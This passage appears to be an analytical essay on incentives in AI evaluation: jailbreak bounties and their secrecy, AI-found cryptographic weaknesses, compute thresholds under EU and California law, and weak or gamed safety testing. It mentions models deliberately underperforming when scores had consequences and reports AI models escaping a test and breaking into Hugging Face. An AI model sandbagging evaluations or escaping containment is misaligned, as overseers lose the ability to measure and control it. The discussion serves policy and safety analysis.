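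AI companies also pay people to defeat the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The usual target is a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past the safeguards on a range of forbidden questions. In May 2025 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for one. That July OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made its ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI chose the participants from invited experts and applicants, and a nondisclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company.

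These terms have no equivalent of the 90-day disclosure deadline. A tester who comes second may earn nothing and still has to keep quiet. Unless the company tells them, outsiders can't know whether anyone broke the safeguards, how many people did, how long it took, or whether the company fixed the weakness. Makers of other models may not hear of a method that would also work on theirs.

There is a good case for some of this secrecy. A vendor can usually patch a software flaw, after which the details are fairly safe to publish. A jailbreak may have no clean fix, and the record of a successful one may include the dangerous answers. This is a reason to withhold the prompts and answers, but a much weaker reason to hide the fact that someone succeeded. A finder can announce that a flaw exists and set a deadline without publishing the method, as Project Zero does.

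In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Outside testers would follow agreed rules and file reports in a standard form. AI companies would accept reports about many kinds of flaws, not only security problems, and promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every company it might concern, because a method that defeats one model often works on others.

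The proposal doesn't depend on bounties, so a tester could report a flaw without selling the right to talk about it. Its weak point is probably the one curl ran into, since an AI model can fill in a standard form in seconds. A centre that accepts reports about any flaw in any model would need enough staff to check them. If it shared the results, at least companies wouldn't each have to check the same false report.

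## Factoring prizes and the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

The curl project paid for flaws so that it could fix them. From 1991 to 2007, RSA Laboratories, which belonged to a company that sold RSA encryption, ran a contest to factor large numbers, though nobody could use the answers for anything.

RSA is one of the two main methods that protect web traffic. It starts with two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, and the public key contains their product. Anyone who can split the product into its primes can work out the private key, and then read messages or forge signatures. A computer can multiply two such primes in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product with an ordinary computer. Key size is measured in bits, or binary digits, and a typical RSA key today has 2,048 bits, which is 617 decimal digits.

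### Prizes for useless factors

The RSA Factoring Challenge began in 1991 with a list of published numbers. Ten years later RSA Laboratories added eight more, with a fixed cash prize for each.

| Size in bits | Prize offered | Publicly factored |
|---|---|---|
| 576 | $10,000 | 2003 |
| 640 | $20,000 | 2005 |
| 704 | $30,000 | 2012, after the prize ended |
| 768 | $50,000 | 2009, after the prize ended |
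| 896 | $75,000 | 2026, after the prize ended |
| 1,024 | $100,000 | None reported |
| 1,536 | $150,000 | None reported |
| 2,048 | $200,000 | None reported |

Nobody uses these numbers to protect anything, so their factors are useful only as proof that somebody can find them. They are very good proof because anyone can check an answer by multiplying, and because RSA Laboratories destroyed the hard drive of the computer that generated the primes, leaving no answer key to steal or train on.

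An unclaimed prize shows much less. A spy agency that could factor 2,048-bit numbers would never reveal that ability for $200,000, so the contest measured only what people were willing to reveal.

RSA Laboratories withdrew the remaining prizes in 2007, saying the industry now understood the strength of common encryption methods much better. Researchers kept factoring the numbers without prizes. Factoring the 768-bit number took the equivalent of about 2,000 years on a single processor core, or 17.5 million hours. Even at one cent an hour, that would cost $175,000, so the $50,000 prize would not have covered it.

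### Two records in September 2026

The public record for factoring RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. It then fell twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's coding agent, Devin. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and both men used otherwise idle machines.

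Cognition and Anthropic could not win any money, and $75,000 would hardly have mattered to either. But they sell Devin and Claude, and a factored number is better advertising than a benchmark score because nobody can suspect that the answer was already available to the model.

That reputation was earned through engineering. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), the work with Claude involved coordinating computing capacity and produced no new algorithm. Publishing it therefore gave attackers little they lacked, but it usefully warned anyone still using 1,024-bit keys, which Weis said were now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips. Compared with an 896-bit number, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor, and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times as much, by the standard estimate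 for the best published method.

Publishing a new mathematical method, by contrast, could put everyone's keys at risk. In July 2026 Anthropic had published new attacks in detail, but according to its *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, they did not affect any system in use. One attack greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out, a complete attack like this is easy to verify, since the finder can send anyone the code to check that it recovers keys.

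### From rumours to a joint statement

In late November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to breaking codes. Elon Musk and others repeated the claim, and within days it became a rumour about factoring.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American government systems, announced with two other agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". However, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum methods rely on different mathematics, which should withstand even a future quantum computer.

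Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms. He expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and did not think criminals could exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, so its confirmation may not be fully independent.

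According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the research had not broken RSA-2048. If so, the rumour was wrong about which problem the research concerned.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published their own account on 5 December. Researchers at each company had independently discovered "in recent months", during tests of unreleased models, that some of the encryption used on the internet is weaker than people thought. The weaknesses come from the mathematics, so they were there from the start. They do not affect the American post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies will move their systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned.

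The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The dates could help a rival work out which model had found the weaknesses and how long it took. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor first. These weaknesses were in mathematics, which no vendor owns, so the companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to publish and when.

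### Who gained from knowing early

An attacker who finds a weakness gains most if nobody else knows about it, because people keep sending secrets through a channel they trust. Intelligence services have the same interest in secrecy, and they can also use a new attack to read old messages. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later.

The NSA both protects communications and intercepts them, so it has reasons to disclose a weakness and reasons to keep it secret. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) speculates that the agency knew of the weakness for years and disclosed it only when AI models could find it too. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new counts against this, though only people with access to classified records could settle the question.

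Bitcoin holders had money at risk because bitcoin uses elliptic curves, the main alternative to RSA, to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that bitcoin's price fell to a two-year low after the NSA's warning. There was no public evidence that anyone could use the findings to steal coins. On 5 December the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and fell back by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

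Some owners may have reacted quickly to the warning, though the timing could be a coincidence. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that four wallets untouched since bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to safer kinds of address within hours of it, about $8.7 million in all at $43,300 a coin.

Staff who knew of the findings could have bet on a fall in bitcoin's price before 2 December. This gave them a market fairly closely tied to their secret, which Hirshleifer's inventor of the cotton gin lacked. A bet against bitcoin earns much less per dollar than a winning prediction-market contract bought at 5 cents. If the price drops by 10 percent, a $1 million bet without borrowed money earns $100,000. But the bitcoin market is large enough to take that bet with little effect on the price. Officials and staff at other companies also knew. Matthew Prince, the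 head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been told something. No public evidence shows that any of these people traded on the information.

Anthropic and OpenAI also had their reputations to consider. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to assure governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A mathematical breakthrough impresses investors, and reporting it privately to the government makes the company look responsible. Neither company necessarily exaggerated, but outsiders can't check the claim as they can check a factored number, so they have to rely on the two governments.

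### What a partial announcement gives away

In 1939 George Dantzig, a student at Berkeley, arrived late for a statistics lecture and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He solved them and later learned that they were well-known unsolved problems. It probably helped that he expected them to have answers.

The announcement gives anyone looking for weaknesses in current cryptography more reason to expect success. Suppose that an intelligence service values a working attack at $500 million and that a serious search costs $50 million. If the chance of success is 2 percent, the search has an expected value of $10 million, so the service doesn't start it. If the announcement raises the chance to 40 percent, even without revealing anything about the method, the expected value rises to $200 million and the service has good reason to start.

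The joint statement also provides some evidence of how hard such weaknesses are to find. Two companies succeeded separately, so a single lucky accident probably doesn't explain it, although they may have found different weaknesses. They used AI models that other developers may soon match.

The NSA's advice to defenders revealed more, and Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, worked out a probable target from it on the day of the warning. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* notes that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. That covers the common 256-bit curves, including P-256, which protects much of the web. The NSA didn't flag RSA and recommended it, along with P-384, as a temporary substitute. It also didn't mention any advance in quantum computers, so Valsorda inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

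This inference is reasonable, but the list alone is fairly weak evidence for it. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier, according to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the agency usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm missing from the list isn't necessarily weak.

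Soon afterwards, the security writer Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though the source may have been repeating Valsorda's guess. Google also plans to make its Chrome browser stop trusting P-256 keys held by the authorities that vouch for websites, starting on 15 March 2027. This plan is probably better evidence than another rumour, because Google will have to deal with any websites that stop working.

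### Should the companies have named the algorithms?

The best argument for not naming the weak algorithm is that the main advice is the same whichever one it is. Anyone who can move to post-quantum methods should do so, and doesn't need to know whether the weakness is in P-256 or somewhere else. Naming the algorithm would help attackers choose where to search, and no new software can protect messages they have already recorded.

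Naming an algorithm also reveals more than naming a faulty program. Project Zero can name a product without revealing much, because the flaw could be anywhere in millions of lines of code, whereas the definition of an elliptic curve fits on a page.

But many organisations can't switch everything at once, so they need to know which older methods are safe in the meantime. Valsorda would use RSA or P-384 as a stopgap where nothing better is available, but Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, which would rule out both. An engineer who has to replace a P-256 certificate this month can't follow both pieces of advice, and either AI company could have settled the matter in a sentence.

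NIST, the agency that sets American civilian standards, published a short statement on 3 December that named no algorithm. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the uncertainty will push organisations into rushed upgrades, which cost more and can take important systems offline. As he understands it, independent experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

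To judge the danger, people would also need to know roughly how many steps the attack takes, as well as the name. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps, or ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. Cryptographers would call an attack that takes 2^100 steps a break, though it would still need 40,000 years at that speed. An attack of 2^80 steps would need two weeks. The companies could publish the approximate number of steps along with the name and still withhold the method.

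The case for naming the algorithms looks stronger after 2 December. A well-funded intelligence service can act on Valsorda's guess and lose only some money if he is wrong. A hospital or a small software company will often wait for an official answer before paying for an upgrade. The remaining secrecy therefore hinders defenders more than the attackers most likely to succeed. This would change if Valsorda is wrong and attackers are searching in the wrong place, which outsiders can't rule out.

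### The NSA asks for a first look

Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency is considering further rules, which may include security clearances for sensitive work and a first look for the agency at significant findings, according to two unnamed sources in the story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

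A pause delays publication and may delay American discoveries, but it doesn't stop foreign researchers. One of the sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic's models could find a weakness by the end of October, Chinese models might find it by the end of January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their own systems by mid-2027, and Britain's target for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Others could therefore find the weakness long before most users are safe. The 90 days are only a rough guide, because a model with the same general ability might still miss the weakness.

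The two companies seem to disagree in public about how much control the government should have. Their joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

A first look would give the NSA early knowledge of every serious weakness that American AI companies find. The agency could use the head start to warn the operators of vulnerable systems or to read other people's messages, and the public would have no way to tell which it had chosen. Researchers would have less reason to look for weaknesses if they might never be able to publish them. One source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

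## Safety thresholds: when a high measurement brings legal duties

A company that wants a high score on a leaderboard may want a low one under a safety rule, because a high measurement can bring extra work, a delay or a blocked release. The European Union and California both single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. AI companies also test their own models for dangerous abilities and promise stricter safeguards for any model that reaches a certain level. The company usually takes these measurements itself and knows the results before anyone else.

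### Two lines drawn in training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. But a company can estimate it fairly easily, even before training starts.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its maker then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against hackers. The maker must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

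Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff as these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that these large developers also send the state their assessments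 of risks from using models internally, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's threshold of 10^25 is old for this field. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite pressure from experts and governments. An amendment to the Act took effect in July but did not roll back any rules already in force, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed the same threshold in September. In California, a state department has until January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definitions in SB 53.

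A company near a threshold can also lobby to move it. MLex reported that France and Germany pushed to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

### A model just under the European line

For many language models, a simple formula gives the compute of a training run. Each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when training adjusts the model. So

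training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24

operations. That is 10 percent below the EU line, and another 11 percent or so would take the model over it. Whether it crosses can therefore depend on what the company counts. In the table, the synthetic text is 2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, written by another model with 400 billion parameters. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10^24 in all.

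| What goes into the count | Total operations |
|---|---|
| The main training run alone | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| The main run, and later training that takes 20 percent as much | 10.8 × 10^24 |
| The main run, and the writing of the synthetic text, which the company keeps private | 10.6 × 10^24 |
| The main run, when the company has published the synthetic text | 9.0 × 10^24 |

The Commission expects companies to count later training, so leaving it out would be a mistake or a breach. Leaving it out also matters more now than when the EU drafted the Act. At that time, pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, used 90 to 99 percent of total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

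Companies must also count the computation used to generate private synthetic text, including discarded drafts. If the company in the table had kept one draft in ten, generating the text alone would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Companies don't have to count the computation used for publicly accessible synthetic text, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. The law therefore gives a company just above the threshold a reason to publish data it would rather keep from rivals, though the data may well be worth more to the company than avoiding the paperwork.

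The exemption for distillation, which means training a model to imitate a larger one, is probably more useful. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations on a large model, keeps it in-house, and trains a smaller one on its answers. The smaller model's total includes the operations used to generate those answers if they are private, but not the 5 × 10^25. The smaller model could stay under the threshold while having much of the larger model's ability. The larger model might still bring duties, since Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts models they never release.

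Even honest estimates can vary. A company may estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running for 28 days perform about 9.6 × 10^24 operations at 40 percent of their top speed and 10.8 × 10^24 at 45 percent. The Commission accepts estimates that the company believes are accurate to within 30 percent, so the true figure could be as high as 11.7 × 10^24 when a company reports 9 × 10^24.

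None of this requires a company to lie, and a low figure may reflect an efficient design. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The formula should use the smaller number, which gives about 3 × 10^24. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the same figure. The model was near the state of the art in 2025 but well below the EU threshold.

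*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent technical way to check the figures companies report. They can ask for documents, though, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

### Silence that came before the law

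Companies' secrecy about training compute began before these thresholds existed. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported the model's training compute, about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. In March 2023 the company withheld the figure for GPT-4, along with the model's size and training data, citing competition and safety. EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold only that December, and California passed SB 53 two years later. OpenAI may have expected some regulation, since the EU was already debating its Act, but the draft then contained no compute threshold.

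Competition is enough to explain why companies keep a model's compute, size and data secret, since a rival who knows them has a good idea of how to build something similar and what it would cost. The thresholds may have added a second reason not to publish compute figures, but they also force some companies to disclose them to officials for the first time. A company above the EU threshold has to report its estimate to the Commission to two significant figures.

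A legal threshold can also give a company a reason to announce a low measurement. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published data on the company's pretraining in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that companies rarely share such data. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic said that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10^26 operations and many had used considerably less. An Anthropic researcher then clarified that the figure includes training done after pretraining.

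If so, some of the most capable models fall below California's threshold, though another commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed it. A likely explanation is that models now gain more ability from each operation, which a threshold set in operations doesn't account for. There is no sign that Anthropic limited its compute to avoid SB 53, a law it had supported.

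### A proposed limit that companies could dodge

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so researchers normally want it as low as possible. Under Pachocki's proposal, a company in a hurry would want its loss to look high so that it appeared not to have reached the limit.

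Kaplan welcomed the idea but raised several objections, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Even a small benefit from dodging the limit would then satisfy the manipulator's condition, d × Q > cost.

Kaplan also objects that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a capability index, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies might respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching a model unwanted behaviour. Kaplan also says companies could use the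 waiting time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about. But a tester who doesn't try very hard to find out what a model can do will get a low result.

### Weak tests and weak models

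Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company should apply if a model has them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon. The frameworks are mostly the companies' own promises, though SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and forbids them to mislead people about following it.

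A test result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to perform as well as it can. They can give it better instructions, more computing time, software tools, extra training on similar problems, or more attempts. Extra computing time probably explains much of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's FrontierMath scores for o3.

The number of attempts alone can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model solves a dangerous problem on 5 percent of its attempts, and a company has promised stricter safeguards for any model with at least a 50 percent chance of solving it. The model is below the threshold if it gets one attempt, but with 20 independent attempts its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer might be willing to try 20 times, so the 64 percent figure may be more relevant.

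A model may also score badly because its makers trained it to refuse dangerous requests. It may still have the dangerous knowledge, which someone who gets past the refusals could use. A commenter in the forum discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* suspected that the British government's testers had only shallow access to that model, and argued that users with more time and newer techniques might later find abilities that such testers had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, let some outside groups turn its safety filters down or off.

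From outside, a weak test looks just like a weak model, because either one produces a low score. Suppose 30 percent of new models have a certain dangerous ability. A thorough test finds it in 90 percent of the models that have it, while a hasty test finds it in 30 percent, and neither raises false alarms. After a thorough test finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4 percent.

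After a hasty test it is

(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7) ≈ 23 percent.

Both companies can truthfully announce that their tests found no dangerous ability, and a reader who doesn't know how thoroughly each one tested can't tell a 4 percent risk from a 23 percent one.

A company can also repeat a test and report only the score that suits it, which is the highest on Arena but would be the lowest under a safety threshold. Suppose a model's true level is 55, the threshold is 50 and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single test would then come out below the threshold 16 percent of the time, and the lowest score from ten tests would be below it 82 percent of the time.

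In experiments, some models have deliberately underperformed when a high score had consequences for them. Even an honest company with a careful method may therefore get a score that understates what its model can do.

### Companies that announced danger

Companies sometimes report that a model might be dangerous, which suggests that they care about more than avoiding duties. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them. It said it could no longer rule out the danger as clearly as it had for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent. Such safeguards cost money, and filters meant to block questions about weapons sometimes also block legitimate questions from biologists.

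Companies have even asked for stricter rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had its reputation to repair after such a public failure, and a stricter law would also bind its competitors, but it would not have asked for one if it had wanted only to avoid legal duties.

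A more cynical explanation is that announcing a model's dangers advertises its capabilities. Critics said this in 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. A customer who reads that a model is dangerously capable in biology may reasonably conclude that it is also useful, and investors may conclude that the company is ahead of its rivals.

The advertising explanation is most convincing when a company warns of danger in an interview but changes nothing, because the publicity is free. A company that also pays for tighter security and accepts that its filters will annoy some customers gives better evidence that it means what it says. Anthropic did both in 2025, so its warning deserves more weight than a bare claim, although the publicity may have covered some of the cost. The warning was also about a possibility, and outsiders could not easily tell how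 close Claude Opus 4 was to the threshold.

The wish to look strong can also keep a company from understating its model. The EU lets a company above the compute line argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category. The company would normally have to show, with evidence such as benchmark results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Few companies want to argue this to the Commission while telling customers that they lead the field. A company that trains models only for its own use has no customers to impress, so it can understate them more comfortably. Andrš notes that OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face break-in attributed the broadest role to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

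### What would expose a low measurement

Outside testers can expose weak elicitation by getting better results from the same model, provided they have enough time and can switch off its refusals. If the company found that a model solved 5 percent of a set of problems and outsiders get 60 percent, the company needs to explain the difference. But if both tests were hasty, their agreement is poor evidence that the model is safe.

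Logs can show how the company reached its number. For compute, they record which chips ran, for how long and for which model, so an inspector could find later training the company left out. For a test of dangerous abilities, they contain the attempts, the instructions and the model's answers. An inspector could see that the model refused 80 of 100 questions, or that the company ran ten tests and reported one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. That access ought to include such records.

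It helps to compare a company's safety tests with the benchmarks it uses in its marketing. If it gave a model 64 attempts and plenty of computing time on a mathematics benchmark, but one attempt and little time on a weapons test, a low score on the weapons test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Some difference can be justified, since experts may have to grade each answer to a weapons question by hand. But a company that knows how to get the most out of its model for a launch announcement can't plausibly claim that it doesn't know how to do the same for a safety test.

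Penalties for false statements make it riskier to hide what the logs contain. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith (DLA Piper, 2025). Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before the law passed, according to a California Assembly analysis. If a false report saves a company $20 million by avoiding a delay, a single $1 million penalty won't deter it, even if it is certain to be caught. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover, which would outweigh the gain if the chance of getting caught was above 1 in 30.

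But a company makes no false statement if it tests lazily and accurately reports that it "found no evidence of dangerous capabilities." The good-faith exception would make a case against it even harder. If the company also has to state how many attempts it allowed, how much computing time it used and whether it turned off the model's refusals, readers can judge its effort and an inspector can check each claim against the logs.

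Employees also know how much effort went into testing. Someone who watched a manager stop a test as the scores began to rise may be the only person who can explain why a model looked safe. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, though legislators removed contractors from its coverage, and the EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

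## What AI developers and evaluators should disclose, keep secret and forbid

Whistleblowers can report a rigged safety test only after the fact, but developers and evaluators can prevent much of the rigging by setting rules before they have a result to protect. They can decide who may see a test, what they will publish about it, and what staff may not do with what they know. Most of these rules require few resources, but there is little evidence that they work, because few organisations have adopted them and some are still only proposals.

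### Before anyone takes the test

Test designers should write down who gains from each possible result and what those people could do to get it. A developer gains from a high score on a coding test and could train on the questions, but gains from a low score on a weapons test and could test half-heartedly. A trader who has bet on a result might bribe a grader. This exercise takes an afternoon, and it would have shown that the payout on the Paris weather bets depended on one poorly guarded thermometer.

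The list should include the test's owner. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the more a score is worth, the more a company gains from influencing the test's design. Without altering any scores, the company can push for the test to cover skills its models are good at, or for the test to be retired when its models start to lose.

Evaluators should also name their funders and everyone who can read the questions or answers, and tell contributors this before they start work. Epoch AI did neither when it launched FrontierMath, but has since disclosed such arrangements. Disclosure may put off some sponsors, but it lets readers ask for separate scores on the problems whose answers the sponsor doesn't have. Epoch later published such scores for some OpenAI models.

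Esposito and Zhang would have regulators go further when a company uses a benchmark to show that it complies with a rule. The company would have to disclose how hard the questions are, who wrote the hardest ones and how they were paid, whether anyone has checked for contamination, and when the test last changed. They concede that transparency is a weak tool, though stronger measures depend on it.

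Finally, the evaluator should set a reporting rule in advance that specifies how many attempts a model gets, how much computing time it may use, what happens if a run crashes, and which score counts. Otherwise, people can make these choices after seeing which ones help. The rule may turn out to be bad, so there has to be a way to change it openly.

### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an event, modelled on the international olympiads for school students, that combines several of these rules. The organisers would publish a syllabus with the limits on each answer but keep even the types of question secret. In their example, a model gets up to 12,000 characters of input and has 30 seconds to reply in at most 1,000 characters.

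The event would run in this order:

1. Anyone may propose tasks, but people who do so normally can't enter a model in the same round.
2. A small committee picks the tasks, encrypts them together with the scoring code, and publishes a hash of the encrypted file. As with the exploit that Charlie Miller was trying to sell, the hash shows later that nobody has changed the file.
3. Companies freeze their entries before anyone outside the committee sees a question.
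4. The organisers run every entry with the same software. If they find a scoring bug, they announce it, fix it and rerun everything.
5. They publish the results, then the questions and the code.

A company could still build 27 versions of a model and enter the best one, but it would have to choose before the exam, using other tests. Luck on those tests wouldn't inflate the published score the way luck with Arena's voters does, so the company would gain only from choosing a version that is actually better.

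Nobody has run such an event, so the evidence is about the problems it is meant to solve. Cruz and Aji cite researchers who wrote new school mathematics questions to match a well-known public set and found that some models were up to 13 percent less accurate on the new questions. Other researchers corrected the errors in the public set and found that one model made eight times as many mistakes as another on the corrected version, though the two had made the same number on the original.

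The weakest point of Cruz and Aji's proposal is probably how companies would enter models they won't hand over. The organisers would have to send the questions to the company's own servers, where it could switch models or get help. Asking some questions twice might reveal a switch, unless the company was careful. Cruz and Aji would report these results separately, as less certain, and that group would include most of the leading commercial models. The 30-second limit makes it hard for a person to step in, but it also rules out problems that a model needs hours to solve.

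A sealed exam is also expensive to run. The organisers can use each question only once, and Cruz and Aji want different people to write the rules, choose the tasks, run the models and report the results. If the exam has only a few tasks, the ranking could depend on which skills the committee happened to pick. Cruz and Aji suggest one event a year alongside ordinary benchmarks, which seems about right.

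### Answers locked until a set date

An easier method is to publish the questions and keep only the answers secret. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished research under the name First Proof. They also posted their proofs in encrypted form and released the key about a week later, on 13 February. Until then, anyone could attempt the questions, but no model could read the proofs online or learn them in training.

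Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. Since anybody can download the scrambled file at the start, the authors can't quietly replace an answer after seeing people's attempts. A hash gives the same protection without releasing the file, but people can work out a short answer from its hash. If the answer is a whole number below a million, a computer can hash every candidate in about a second and find the match. The authors should therefore add a long random string to the answer before hashing it, and reveal both later.

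Neither method shows that the answers are right or that nobody leaked them. The release date is also only a promise, because the authors hold the key and could release it early or give it to a friend.

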